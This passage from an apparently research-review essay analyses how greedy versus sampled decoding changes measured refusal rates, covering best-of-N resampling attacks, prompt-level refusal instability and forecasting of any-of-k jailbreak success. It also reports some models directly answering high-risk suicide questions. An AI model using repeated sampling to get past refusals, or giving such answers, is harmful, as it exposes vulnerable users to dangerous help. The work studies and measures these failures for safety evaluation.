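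The greedy rate can also equal the average rate under sampling and still miss prompts that the model sometimes answers. If 60 of the 90 refused prompts in the counterexample had p = 0.05 instead of 0, they would add 3 expected non-refusals under sampling, exactly offsetting the 3 that the answered prompts lose. The greedy rate and the average would both be 10%, but a user who sent each prompt ten times would get at least one non-refusal on about 34% of them. Scholten and colleagues found a similar match for two unlearning methods. The mean score over sampled answers equalled the greedy score, even though individual answers varied considerably in how much they revealed.

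### What is guaranteed

More attempts raise the any-of-k rate, but not necessarily above the greedy rate. At k = 1, the any-of-k rate is the average sampled rate. *Stochastic CHAOS* labels the k = 1 end of its risk curves as greedy evaluation, but one random sample and one greedy answer can have quite different chances of failing. It also attributes the entire gap between the any-of-k and greedy rates to prompts that look safe under greedy decoding. That assumes that prompts which fail under greedy decoding will also fail in at least one of the k samples, which is reasonable for large k but not for small k. In the counterexample with no hidden non-refusals, the any-of-k rate is 7% at k = 1, 9.1% at k = 2 and just under 10% at k = 10. It approaches the greedy rate but never exceeds it.

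A greedy test understates the residual rate whenever any prompt it records as refused has p above zero, because it implicitly assigns all those prompts a non-refusal rate of zero. *Stochastic CHAOS* proves a version of this for repeated attempts: if the greedy answer is safe but p is at least 1%, then 16 samples have at least about a 15% chance of including a failure that the greedy test misses. The proof is correct, but it covers only prompts whose greedy answer is safe, not those where greedy decoding overstates the non-refusal rate.

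The guarantee is also weak. Under plain sampling, the model gives every token some probability, however small, so p is never exactly zero. (Top-p sampling can make it zero by removing the unlikely tokens.) A p of one in a billion would satisfy the guarantee but make no practical difference. Researchers therefore have to measure the size of the residual rate, and for the average sampled rate they also have to measure the direction of the error.

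## Does greedy decoding understate the average rate?

To find out whether greedy decoding understates or overstates the average rate, a tester needs a greedy answer and several sampled answers to every prompt in the same set. Few studies report both, and their results conflict.

Scholten and colleagues sampled 1,024 answers to one harmful request from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, and measured the share that were toxic. For every model they tested, this share was well above the greedy result, as critics of greedy decoding would expect. But results from one prompt are weak evidence about an average over many prompts. If the greedy answer was a refusal, sampling could only match or raise the score.

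### Llama 2 at 49 decoding settings

The most detailed evidence comes from Chouldechova and colleagues, who re-ran experiments from 2023 by Huang and colleagues. Huang and colleagues had reported that some decoding settings made open chat models much more likely to comply with harmful requests than greedy decoding did. Chouldechova and colleagues re-ran the experiments to measure how much of the increase came from the settings and how much from counting the best of many tries.

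They used the same 100 harmful prompts and the same 49 settings, which vary the temperature, top-p, or top-k, a similar limit that keeps only the k most probable tokens. At each setting they sampled 49 answers to every prompt, for a total of about 240,000 answers per model. They also added temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0, because the original range stopped at 1.0. A classifier from the original study labelled the answers.

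For the Llama 2 chat model with 13 billion parameters, the average sampled rate stayed near 0.2 at every setting except the highest temperatures. One of the 49 settings, top-k with k = 1, is equivalent to greedy decoding, so the greedy rate was also about 0.2. Greedy decoding therefore did not noticeably understate the average on this model and these prompts. But the any-of-49 rate rose with temperature, top-k and top-p. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that the higher success rates came from combining many tries with settings that were more random, which partly contradicts the claim that the settings themselves made models more vulnerable.

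The result was less clear for the 7-billion-parameter version, whose average rate rose more noticeably with temperature. The two models differed even though they come from the same developer and were tested with the same prompts and judge, so there is little reason to expect the same answer for all models.

Chouldechova and colleagues also tried 160 prompts from another jailbreak study, and again the average changed little across settings. This is weaker evidence because many of those prompts were not really harmful. One asked how adult content creators manage their online presence. A model may well answer such a question under any decoding rule, which would help keep the average steady.

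### How p can spread out without changing the average

Sampling changes the any-of-49 rate a lot but the average only a little. To see how this can happen, suppose a model decoding greedily answers 20 of 100 prompts and refuses the other 80. At some higher temperature, p is 0.7 on the 20 prompts it answered, 0.15 on 40 of the prompts it refused, and still zero on the remaining 40.

The 20 answered prompts now give 14 expected non-refusals instead of 20, but the 40 prompts with p = 0.15 give 6 that greedy decoding would have missed, so the average stays at 20%. However, almost every prompt with p = 0.15 will produce at least one non-refusal in 49 tries, so the any-of-49 rate rises from 20% to 60%.

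Chouldechova and colleagues saw this kind of change in their histograms of p and describe it as an increase in entropy, meaning that the values of p were less concentrated in a few places. (Entropy is not the same as variance. In the example above the variance falls, because 20 prompts move inwards from p = 1.)

Increases in p raise the any-of-k rate, but decreases usually have little effect on it. A prompt whose p drops from 1 to 0.7 will still almost always succeed at least once in a long series of tries. This is why the comparison between Huang and colleagues' attack and its competitor was misleading. They had 392 answers per prompt, eight from each of 49 settings, so a prompt could count as a success if p was well above zero at just one setting. A scoring model chose the most promising of the 392 answers, and the judge assessed only that one. Having the judge check every answer would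 have raised the rate only modestly, according to Chouldechova and colleagues' own runs.

The competing attack got only one answer per request, but it went through 500 candidate prompts to reach the one it used. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would have counted the best of 392 of those prompts.

### Seven newer models at a high temperature

Howard and colleagues compared greedy and sampled refusal rates on newer models, using 1,300 harmful prompts (100 from JailbreakBench, 200 from XSTest and 1,000 from WildJailbreak). Seven open models each answered every prompt once with greedy decoding and ten times with sampling at T = 2.0. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts refused, first under greedy decoding and then on average under sampling.

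| Model | JailbreakBench | XSTest | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.0 → 88.6 | 86.0 → 81.6 | 75.6 → 73.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97.0 → 95.9 | 86.5 → 84.8 | 86.5 → 83.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 96.0 → 89.0 | 86.5 → 81.8 | 88.3 → 78.7 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 96.0 → 96.1 | 83.5 → 85.1 | 82.2 → 80.4 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 95.0 → 94.1 | 91.0 → 85.5 | 85.0 → 78.6 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 95.0 → 95.0 | 83.0 → 82.8 | 76.9 → 75.7 |
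| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.0 → 86.3 | 96.0 → 91.3 | 73.7 → 71.9 |

Sampling gave a lower refusal rate than greedy decoding in 18 of the 21 comparisons. On JailbreakBench, the rate fell by 7 points for Qwen3.8-27B and didn't change for Gemma-4-12B. Across the three sets combined, sampling lowered every model's refusal rate, by amounts ranging from about 1 point for Gemma-4-12B to about 9 points for Qwen3.8-27B.

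On XSTest, greedy decoding instead overstated the average non-refusal rate for Gemma-4-E2B. It gave non-refusals on 16.5% of the harmful prompts, compared with just under 15% under sampling. The gap is small, but gibberish can't explain it, because gibberish would have raised the sampled rate. On WildJailbreak, greedy decoding understated the same model's rate, so the direction of the gap can depend on the prompts as well as the model.

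Howard and colleagues report enough detail on Qwen2.5-7B to calculate how many refusals sampling removed and how many it added. Under greedy decoding, the model refused 1,019 of the 1,300 harmful prompts and answered 281. In an average sampled run at T = 2.0, it failed to refuse about 76 of the 1,019 but refused about 40 of the 281. The new refusals offset more than half of the lost ones, so the non-refusal rate rose only from 21.6% to 24.3%. A tester who sampled only the prompts refused under greedy decoding would have missed the 40 new refusals.

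Refusal-gated decoding, the method Howard and colleagues tested, removes the first half of this error. The software starts a greedy answer and compares its opening with a list of known refusal openings. If they match, the user gets the greedy refusal. The software discards the greedy text and samples a new answer from the original prompt only if there is no match.

Under this method, the refusal rate was often higher than under greedy decoding. Gemma-4-E2B refused 86.2% of the harmful XSTest prompts, compared with 83.5% under greedy decoding. The method keeps nearly all the greedy refusals and samples responses to the other prompts, some of which the model then refuses. This is direct evidence that a greedy test misses refusals as well as non-refusals.

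These figures are for a temperature well above the usual defaults, and the effect may be much smaller in ordinary use. Howard and colleagues don't give the full comparison at lower temperatures, but they do report how often sampling failed to repeat a greedy refusal. On JailbreakBench, Qwen3.8-27B failed to repeat 12.9% of its greedy refusals at T = 2.0, 4.3% at T = 1.5 and 2.9% at T = 1.0. The 2.9% is fewer than four prompts per run, including any harmless ones that the model had refused by mistake. So at T = 1.0, greedy decoding could have understated the average non-refusal rate on the 100 harmful prompts by at most about 4 points.

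Most of the models also ran with their default limits on unlikely tokens. For Qwen2.5-7B, these were a top-p of 0.8 and a top-k of 20. Sampling at T = 2.0 without such limits would be much more random.

### When high temperature produces gibberish

Raising the temperature can make a model less likely to refuse but also less able to write a usable answer. Tokens that make no sense in context become more likely, and once the model samples one, it has to continue from text that includes it.

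This is more likely to happen in long answers. Suppose such tokens have a combined probability of 1% at every step. A 30-token refusal then has a 74% chance of containing none of them, while a 300-token answer has a 5% chance. Compliant answers are often longer than refusals, so high temperatures may spoil a larger share of them. A judge that checks for useful harmful content could then report less compliance at a high temperature than at a moderate one, even if the model is more likely to start answering.

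Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, sampled 1,000 answers from Llama 3.1 8B to each unaltered harmful request and counted the request as a success if any answer was harmful. The success rate peaked near T = 1.0. It was lower at low temperatures, where the model kept to rigid refusals, and dropped sharply at high temperatures as the answers became incoherent.

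Incoherent answers can determine the result of a whole test. In a pilot run with Llama-3.1-8B's default top-p of 0.9, Howard and colleagues' software flagged 70.5% of answers as degenerate at T = 1.5 and 99.97% at T = 2.0. They switched to a different rule for excluding unlikely tokens, which kept the text coherent. Had they kept the default, the refusal rate at T = 2.0 would have depended almost entirely on how the judge classified gibberish. It would have been close to 100% under the SORRY-Bench rule, which counts any answer without real help as a refusal, and close to zero under their own rule.

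Some of the refusals lost in the table above therefore became gibberish rather than coherent answers. The worst case was Qwen3.8-27B on WildJailbreak, where up to 7.2% of the sampled answers were incoherent. If that share applies to the harmful prompts, only about 2.4 points of the 9.6-point fall in refusals came from extra coherent non-refusals. Qwen2.5-7B was much less affected. Of the 76 refusals it lost per run, about 63 became coherent non-refusals and about 12 became gibberish. Leaving out the gibberish reduces the gap between its greedy and sampled non-refusal rates from 2.7 points to at most 1.8.

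The results at the highest temperatures in the Llama 2 experiment call for some caution for the same reason. Huang and colleagues had already found that their classifier wrongly labelled some answers containing no ordinary text as successes, and they had to filter those answers out. Similar errors could shift the average at the temperatures where it stopped being flat.

### Greedy decoding outside safety tests

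Tests of ability usually show the opposite gap, with models scoring higher under greedy decoding than on average with sampling, so sampling does not always reveal more of whatever a test counts. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the greedy scores of seven models with their average scores over 16 to 128 sampled runs at T = 1.0. All seven scored higher with greedy decoding on both GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. Llama-3-8B passed 58.5% of the programming tasks with greedy decoding but only 31.8% on average with sampling.

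The main exception was AlpacaEval, a set of fairly simple open-ended requests. Sampling scored higher there for six of the seven models, though mostly by a point or less. Song and colleagues suggest that the type and difficulty of the tasks explain the difference. An open-ended request has many good answers, so a stray token is less likely to spoil the response than it would be in a programming task.

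These results are consistent with greedy decoding acting like rounding, in that it tends to exaggerate whichever kind of result a model usually produces. This is often a correct solution for a capable model on a programming test, and usually a refusal for a chat model on a refusal test. The comparison is loose, because one wrong token can make a program fail while a refusal can still be a refusal after many changes of wording, but it does show that greedy scores don't inherently tend to be too low.

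The gap also varies enough between models to change their ranking. In Song and colleagues' results on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult technical requests, Qwen2-7B scored slightly above Llama-3-8B with greedy decoding (23.7 against 23.5) but below it with sampling (16.1 against 18.4). Beyer and colleagues found that safety rankings can change too, since a model that looks safer when each prompt gets one answer can look less safe when each gets fifty. In Howard and colleagues' results, the ranking can change even on the average rate. Qwen3.8-27B's refusal rate on the JailbreakBench prompts was slightly higher than Gemma-4-12B's under greedy decoding, but 6 points lower under sampling at T = 2.0.

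### The version of the claim that holds up

Greedy decoding does not always understate the average non-refusal rate. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the greedy and average rates were almost the same at ordinary temperatures. For Gemma-4-E2B, greedy decoding slightly overstated the average rate on XSTest.

There is good evidence that, for chat models that refuse most of a benchmark's harmful prompts, greedy decoding often gives a non-refusal rate a few points below the sampled average, and that the gap can grow at high temperatures. Most of this evidence comes from small open models. The studies don't measure the gap for the large closed models behind popular chat services, which could behave differently.

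A gap of a few points can be a large relative increase. For Qwen3.8-27B on JailbreakBench, non-refusals nearly tripled, from 4% to 11% at T = 2.0, although an unknown part of the increase was gibberish. For Qwen2.5-7B, they rose by about an eighth, from 21.6% to 24.3%. The increases differ too much for a standard correction to turn a published greedy score into a sampled average.

The condition from the previous section gives a rough idea of when greedy decoding stops understating the average rate. At T = 2.0, Qwen2.5-7B failed to refuse about 7.5% of the time on prompts it greedily refused, and refused about 14% of the time on prompts it greedily answered. If both percentages held on a test with more prompts that the model answers, greedy decoding would overstate the average once the greedy rate passed about 34%. The percentages would probably change somewhat with different prompts. But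 many jailbreak tests, and tests of models with little safety training, have greedy rates well above a third, and there greedy decoding could easily overstate the average, contrary to the usual warning.

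## How many prompts are refused only some of the time, and which

To find the prompts that a model refuses only some of the time, a tester has to send each prompt repeatedly and compare the answers, because an average sampled rate doesn't show which prompts the non-refusals come from. Several studies have done this since 2024. Their figures range from about 9% of prompts to more than half, partly because the studies count different things.

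### Labels that change between runs

Larsen gives the most detailed count for harmful requests. Larsen tested four open models, each with 7 to 12 billion parameters, on 876 requests, 491 from AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful requests, and 385 from HarmBench. Each model answered every request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0). A seed is a number that fixes the sequence of random draws, so a new seed normally gives a new answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each of the 70,080 answers as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance.

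Larsen summarises each prompt with a stability index:

stability index = (number of answers with the most common label) / (number of answers)

One request for copyrighted content, for example, got 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full answers, so its index is 11/20, or 0.55. An index of 1 means that all 20 answers got the same label, though not necessarily refusal. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if its index is below 0.8, meaning fewer than 16 of the 20 answers agree. The flip rate is a looser measure because it counts every prompt with even one answer labeled differently from the rest.

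| Model | Answers refused | Flip rate, all 20 answers | Unstable prompts | Flip rate, 5 answers at T = 0 | Flip rate, 5 answers at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 78.5% | 18.4% | 6.7% | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 27.3% | 10.4% | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 81.3% | 26.3% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 92.5% | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.0% | 18.4% |

(These figures come from the October 2026 version of the paper and differ from those in earlier versions.)

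A high refusal rate doesn't guarantee consistency. Qwen 3 8B refused far more often than the other three models and had the highest overall flip rate. Gemma refused least often and had the lowest flip rate.

A prompt counts as a flip even if the model refuses it 19 times and once gives a vague answer full of warnings, so these numbers are not the share of harmful requests that sometimes get harmful help. Larsen checked how much this matters by merging the labels. The flip rate averaged 24.9% over the four models with three labels, 17.8% when partial answers counted as compliance, and 11.4% when they counted as refusals.

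A partial answer is not a refusal, so the best estimate here is that these models refused 17.8% of prompts only some of the time. The 11.4% figure is the share of prompts that got full compliance in some answers but not in others. Both figures pool answers from four temperatures, so a user at one fixed temperature would see fewer prompts with mixed results.

The flip rate also depends on how many answers the tester collects. A prompt with a non-refusal probability of 0.05 has a 23% chance of showing a flip in five answers and a 64% chance in twenty. The columns for 5 and 20 answers are therefore not directly comparable, and neither are flip rates from papers that drew different numbers of answers. The stability index is less affected, because one answer that differs from the other nineteen lowers it only to 0.95.

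Here too, sampling made labels less predictable without making the average answer more compliant. Averaged over the four models, 7.8% of prompts flipped at T = 0 and 19.4% at T = 1. The flips at T = 0 come from hardware and judge errors instead of random sampling, and such errors presumably add to the count at T = 1 too. Compliance was lowest at T = 1, at 3.0% of answers. Larsen suggests that some answers at that temperature may have been too incoherent to engage with the request. The 3.0% also excludes partial answers, so compliance could have fallen while the total non-refusal rate stayed the same.

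Larsen also found that, within each model, prompts with higher compliance were less stable (the rank correlation ran from −0.47 to −0.70), and took this as a sign that models waver more on borderline requests. I would not put much weight on

 that, because it follows largely from the arithmetic. A prompt that gets 20 refusals has an index of 1 and no compliance. Each compliant answer then lowers the index until compliance becomes the most common label, and few prompts get that far in models that refuse four fifths of the time or more. A negative correlation would appear whether or not the prompts were borderline in any other sense.

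### Copyright and self-harm requests

The kind of request is better evidence. Larsen sorted the prompts into 12 categories by searching them for keywords, and the categories differed enormously.

| Category | Prompts | Mean stability index | Unstable prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 112 | 0.568 | 89.3% |
| Misinformation | 30 | 0.822 | 20% |
| Hacking | 118 | 0.862 | 22% |
| Self-harm | 15 | 0.990 | 0% |

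Copyright requests made up only 13% of the test, but about 100 of the 112 were unstable. Their compliance rate, 45.9%, was also the highest of any category. Larsen attributes this to the models having no clear standard for whether reproducing a copyrighted text is harmful, whereas safety training gives clear guidance on self-harm. That seems plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it.

Larsen doesn't say which model the category figures describe, and they don't quite fit the overall results. Copyright, hacking and misinformation alone would contribute about 132 unstable prompts, but the highest total in the paper is about 125, for Llama 3.1 8B under a different judge. Some prompts may have been counted twice because they matched the keywords for two categories. The gap between copyright and self-harm is far too wide for double counting to explain, but 15 self-harm prompts are too few to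 show that such requests are always stable.

Copyright requests apparently account for most of the unstable prompts, and a benchmark without them would probably have given a much lower overall figure. The overall figure is therefore not a good measure of how reliably a small model refuses to help with violence or fraud.

The requests' wording predicted stability only weakly. Prompts with obviously alarming words were slightly more stable (a correlation of 0.18), and prompts with several sentences were slightly less stable (−0.21). Larsen presents these results as exploratory, and the copyright prompts could explain some of them.

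### Prompts with no failures in 100 answers

Broadwater's stress test used fewer prompts and more answers. It ran five prompts from each of 18 AIR-Bench risk categories on GPT-4o, GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B. The deep test collected 100 answers per prompt at T = 0, 50 at T = 0.5 and 20 at T = 0.8.

For all four models, fewer prompts were free of failures in the deep test than in the shallow test of three answers. This is nearly inevitable, because a prompt stops counting as failure-free the first time it fails, so the share of failure-free prompts can't rise as a tester adds answers. The share also doesn't distinguish prompts that fail every time from those that fail once in a hundred, and a tester who has already run a shallow test learns only about the rare failures from a deep one.

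Average failure rates are more informative because extra answers make an average more precise without pushing it up or down. Gemma failed in 19.5% of its answers at T = 0 and GPT-OSS failed in 7.8%, but their shallow scores were nearly the same (0.978 and 0.989 out of 1). Broadwater concludes that shallow testing hid a large difference in reliability.

But the number of answers can't explain that gap. Both tests used the same prompts at the same temperature. Broadwater's scoring table gives half a point for an answer that neither refuses nor provides harmful content. Under that table, Gemma's answers in the deep test would score about 0.88, well below 0.978. The difference is much too large to be chance, so something else must have changed between the two tests, perhaps the way the judge applied the scoring rules.

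"Failure" here also includes gibberish, which made up 6.1 points of GPT-OSS's 7.8%. The other 1.7 points were coherent non-refusals or harmful answers. Gemma produced essentially no gibberish. It failed about 2.5 times as often as GPT-OSS when gibberish is counted, and about 11 times as often when it is left out.

GPT-OSS's failure rate fell from about 8% at T = 0 to about 3% at T = 0.8, probably because it produced less gibberish, while the other three models' rates barely changed with temperature. Other kinds of failure made up only 1.7 points at T = 0, so at least 3 points of the fall must have come from a drop in gibberish. Greedy decoding can make a model repeat itself, and the judge's instructions count repetitive nonsense as gibberish, but Broadwater doesn't report whether GPT-OSS's gibberish was repetitive.

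The choice of prompts affected Gemma's failure rate more than temperature did. In a preliminary run on different prompts, Gemma failed 5.5% of the time at T = 0 and 7.6% at T = 1, a difference of about 2 percentage points. Its failure rate at T = 0 was 14 points higher on the main set of prompts.

### A flip rate above one half

Prasad and Pal (2026) report the highest flip rate in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*. Quantization means storing a model's parameters with fewer bits so that it takes fewer computing resources to run. They tested nine models from six families at three levels of precision and six temperatures from 0 to 1, and a panel of six judge models labelled about 322,000 answers.

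At T = 1, the flip rate reached 53.0% among models that were already vulnerable. This is the top of the range and shouldn't be read as typical. Average attack success changed only modestly even where flips were common, much as it did for the larger Llama 2 model in Chouldechova and colleagues' experiment. Prasad and Pal conclude that safety claims about higher temperatures should include a measure of stability as well as an average.

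Quantizing the models to 4 bits left attack success unchanged or lower in seven of the nine. It rose clearly only in SmolLM3-3B, the weakest model to begin with, from 18.5% to 36.0%. Quantization and temperature generally didn't worsen each other's effects, so quantization doesn't explain most of the flips.

### Suicide-related questions asked 100 times each

The best data on widely used commercial models come from a 2025 suicide prevention study in *Psychiatric Services*. McBain and colleagues asked 13 clinicians to rate 30 questions by how much a direct answer might help someone harm themselves, then put every question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. According to 404 Media's *ChatGPT answered high risk questions about suicide new study finds*, they used GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro in October 2024.

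Petrova (2025), in *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds*, reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini refused the very-high-risk questions every time. On high-risk questions, ChatGPT gave a direct answer 78% of the time, Claude 69% and Gemini 20%.

The 78% is an average, so ChatGPT could have refused each question some of the time, or it could have nearly always answered some questions and nearly always refused others. One of the researchers told the Harvard Gazette (*How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling*, 2025) that ChatGPT answered one of the high-risk questions 100% of the time.

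A follow-up study gives a count for every question, which makes it possible to tell the two apart. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) put the same 30 questions to five newer models in March 2026: GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Scout. They asked each question 100 times through the developer programming interface (API), at T = 0.7 where the model supported it, and 100 times through the consumer app.

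Five models and 30 questions make 150 model-question pairs for each route. The table shows how many pairs had both direct and non-direct answers.

| Clinicians' rating | Questions | Mixed through the API | Mixed through the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high risk | 6 | 6 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| High | 5 | 8 of 25 | 18 of 25 |
| Medium | 10 | 10 of 50 | 23 of 50 |
| Low | 5 | 1 of 25 | 2 of 25 |
| Very low | 4 | 0 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
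| **All** | **30** | **25 of 150 (17%)** | **53 of 150 (35%)** |

Many of these combinations produced only one or two unusual answers in 100, and a few of those may be labelling errors (the judge's labels matched those of human coders on 96.3% of a sample). Eight of the 150 combinations meet Larsen's threshold for an unstable prompt through the API, and 16 meet it through the app.

A category average can hide how consistently a model responds to each question. Through the API, Llama 4 Scout gave direct answers to 80% of the high-risk questions, answering four of the five every time and refusing the other every time. For each of the 30 questions, all 100 of its API answers got the same label. But through Meta's app, 16 of the 30 questions had mixed answers.

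The app results can't be attributed to token sampling alone, because companies add their own instructions, filters and other features to their apps. One of Cantor and colleagues' examples of a non-direct answer, a message that a search had "come up empty", is not a refusal. A direct answer isn't always a failure either, since a clinician would usually want someone who asks for advice about their own suicidal thoughts to get one.

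### Ambiguous requests and plainly dangerous ones

The table fits the common view that models are most consistent at the extremes of risk and least consistent in between. The fit is even better for the most explicit questions. Three of the six very-high-risk questions were directly about how to make an attempt succeed, and they got only 3 direct answers out of 3,000 responses, all from Gemini's app.

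The other three very-high-risk questions asked for facts that could serve the same purpose. All six mixed API combinations in the top row of the table come from these questions. In another three combinations, the model answered every time. The clinicians gave all six questions the same rating, so the models' consistency seems to have depended more on how openly a question stated a harmful purpose than on how dangerous the clinicians thought the answer would be.

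A later version of a model may answer questions that an earlier version consistently refused. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave no direct answers to the very-high-risk questions in 2024, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered them directly in 289 of 600 API responses in 2026. It gave no direct answers to them in the app.

Models can also be inconsistent in refusing requests that are not ambiguous. Nguyen and colleagues repeated plainly harmful requests from AdvBench 100 times each, and half of the requests succeeded at least once according to the strictest judge. Llama 2 7B complied with none of them when it gave only one answer to each. If a model refuses a prompt 99% of the time, 20 answers will usually all be refusals, so some of the stable prompts in Larsen's test may be of this kind.

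A model can also refuse borderline prompts every time. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of biology research prompts, includes 12 that its designers classed as borderline, and it reports that Claude Opus 4.7 refused them in all 60 trials, under each of five framings. The model also refused 92% of the benign prompts under the standard framing, so the borderline ones were well inside the range it refuses. A prompt is unstable when the model gives substantial probability to both refusing and complying, and a human label such as "borderline" is only a rough guide to that.

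### How far the small-model results carry over

Larsen notes that larger or closed models may behave differently from the four in the study. Evidence now shows that intermittent refusal also occurs in much more capable models, but not whether it is equally common in them.

The largest screening of recent commercial models was a by-product of research on persuasion. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) sent 7,664 prompts once each to six models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at their default sampling settings. Jordan then collected four new answers to every refused prompt that was not openly harmful, which gave 18,072 answers across about 4,500 model-prompt pairs. In about 400 of these pairs (9%), the four new answers included both refusals and non-refusals.

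The true share is probably higher, because four answers will miss most rare non-refusals and Jordan counted an answer only if two judges agreed on its label. A prompt that a model refused at first and then answered four times in a row didn't count as mixed. But the prompts were benign or controversial, and models may be more inconsistent on these than on openly harmful ones. The number of mixed prompts varied from 9 for one model to 144 for another, so there is no typical figure even among current commercial models.

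None of these studies ran Larsen's 876 requests on a large commercial model, which would be the obvious test of whether the 17.8% figure holds for such models. Until someone does, the figure is best treated as applying only to small models and to a prompt set with many copyright requests.

Results for one commercial model may not hold for its successor. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) describes a test in which chatbots had to score a pseudo-scientific statement about human genetics. GPT-5.1 Chat refused in 6 of 20 runs and in 3 of 20 in a later round, even though the temperature was set to 0. GPT-5.2 Chat, which replaced it, gave a score in all 20 runs.

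## How the chance of at least one non-refusal grows with repeated attempts

If each attempt at a prompt independently has probability p of a non-refusal, the chance of at least one non-refusal in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For a model that refuses the prompt 99 times out of 100 (p = 0.01), this chance is 1% for one attempt, 9.6% for 10, 63% for 100 and above 99.99% for 1,000.

### Why a benchmark follows a different curve

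A benchmark's any-of-k rate is the average of many such curves, one for each prompt, and the average has a different shape. For example, two hypothetical tests of 100 prompts could both have an average sampled rate of 1%. In one, every prompt has p = 0.01. In the other, 10 prompts have p = 0.091 and 90 have p = 0.001.

| Attempts per prompt | All prompts at 0.01 | 10 prompts at 0.091, 90 at 0.001 |
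|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 19% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 67% |

In the mixed test, nearly all of the ten easier prompts have produced a non-refusal by the hundredth attempt. After that, any further increase depends mostly on the other 90, which need about 1,000 attempts each on average. A real benchmark slows down in the same way, but more gradually. The prompts that a model still refuses after many attempts are mostly those with the lowest p, so each extra attempt produces a first non-refusal on fewer prompts.

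Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, provide a good example. They sampled five answers to each of the 5,694 AIR-Bench 2024 prompts and then, in a separate run, 150 answers to each. About 7.5% of Qwen 2.5 7B's answers were unsafe in both runs. If every prompt had p = 0.075, about 32% of the prompts would have failed at least once in five answers, and practically all of them in 150. The actual shares were 13.5% and 27.3%. (This study and most of the others below count unsafe or harmful answers instead of non-refusals.)

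Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained the shape of the average curve in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* They used data from an earlier attack study that repeatedly tried 159 HarmBench requests on several commercial models. For each individual request, the gap between the success rate and 100% shrank exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. For most models, the gap between the average success rate and 100% followed a power law, so every tenfold increase in attempts divided it by roughly the same number.

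The power law provably depends on how many prompts have a per-attempt success probability p close to zero. If the density of prompts near zero is proportional to p^(b−1), the gap between the average success rate and 100% eventually shrinks in proportion to k^(−b), where k is the number of attempts. Under mild conditions, the reverse also holds. Llama 3 8B was an exception, and its gap closed faster than any power law. This fits the theory, because every request succeeded within the number of attempts allowed, so no group of very resistant prompts slowed the curve.

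### Forecasting many attempts from a few

Measuring an any-of-1,000 rate on 159 prompts takes 159,000 answers. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, developed SABER, a method that forecasts the rate from far fewer answers. It describes the spread of p across prompts with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) had already used a Beta distribution for repeated attempts at mathematics and programming problems, and Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, had fitted one to harmful requests as well.

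The tester starts by sending every prompt n times and counting the successes, s, for each. The next step is to find the Beta distribution that best explains those counts. Its density is

f(p) = p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1) / B(α, β)

where B is a constant that makes the total probability 1. The two parameters control the shape. A small α puts many prompts close to p = 0, a small β puts many close to p = 1, and the mean is α/(α + β).

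It would be simpler to treat s/n as each prompt's true p and fit the curve to those values, but with few answers per prompt this can be badly wrong. A prompt with no successes in 10 attempts may well have a p of 0.05. SABER instead chooses the α and β that make the observed counts as probable as possible, where the probability of s successes in n attempts is

P(s) = [n! / (s! (n − s)!)] × B(s + α, n − s + β) / B(α, β)

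This is the beta-binomial distribution. It allows for both the differences between prompts and the luck of a small sample.

The last step is to extrapolate:

any-of-k rate ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × k^(−α)

The gamma function, Γ, extends factorials to non-whole numbers, with Γ(4) = 3! = 6. Feng and colleagues use α = 0.4 and β = 4 in a simulation. With these values, the term in square brackets is 10.14/6, or about 1.69. For 1,000 attempts, k^(−α) is 0.063, so the forecast is 1 − 1.69 × 0.063, or 89%.

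The approximation is meant only for large k, and at k = 1 it gives an impossible rate of −69%. The exact formula replaces k^(−α) with Γ(β + k)/Γ(α + β + k), and gives rates of about 9%, 41%, 74% and 89% for 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts. If every prompt had the same p of 0.09, the rate would be above 99.9% at 100 attempts.

Progress after that is slow. Each tenfold increase in attempts leaves a fraction 10^(−α) of the remaining prompts still refused, which is 40% here. Reaching 95% would take about 6,600 attempts per prompt, and reaching 99% about 370,000. A smaller α makes the remaining refusals last longer. (Feng and colleagues say the opposite in one passage, but their formula is clear.)

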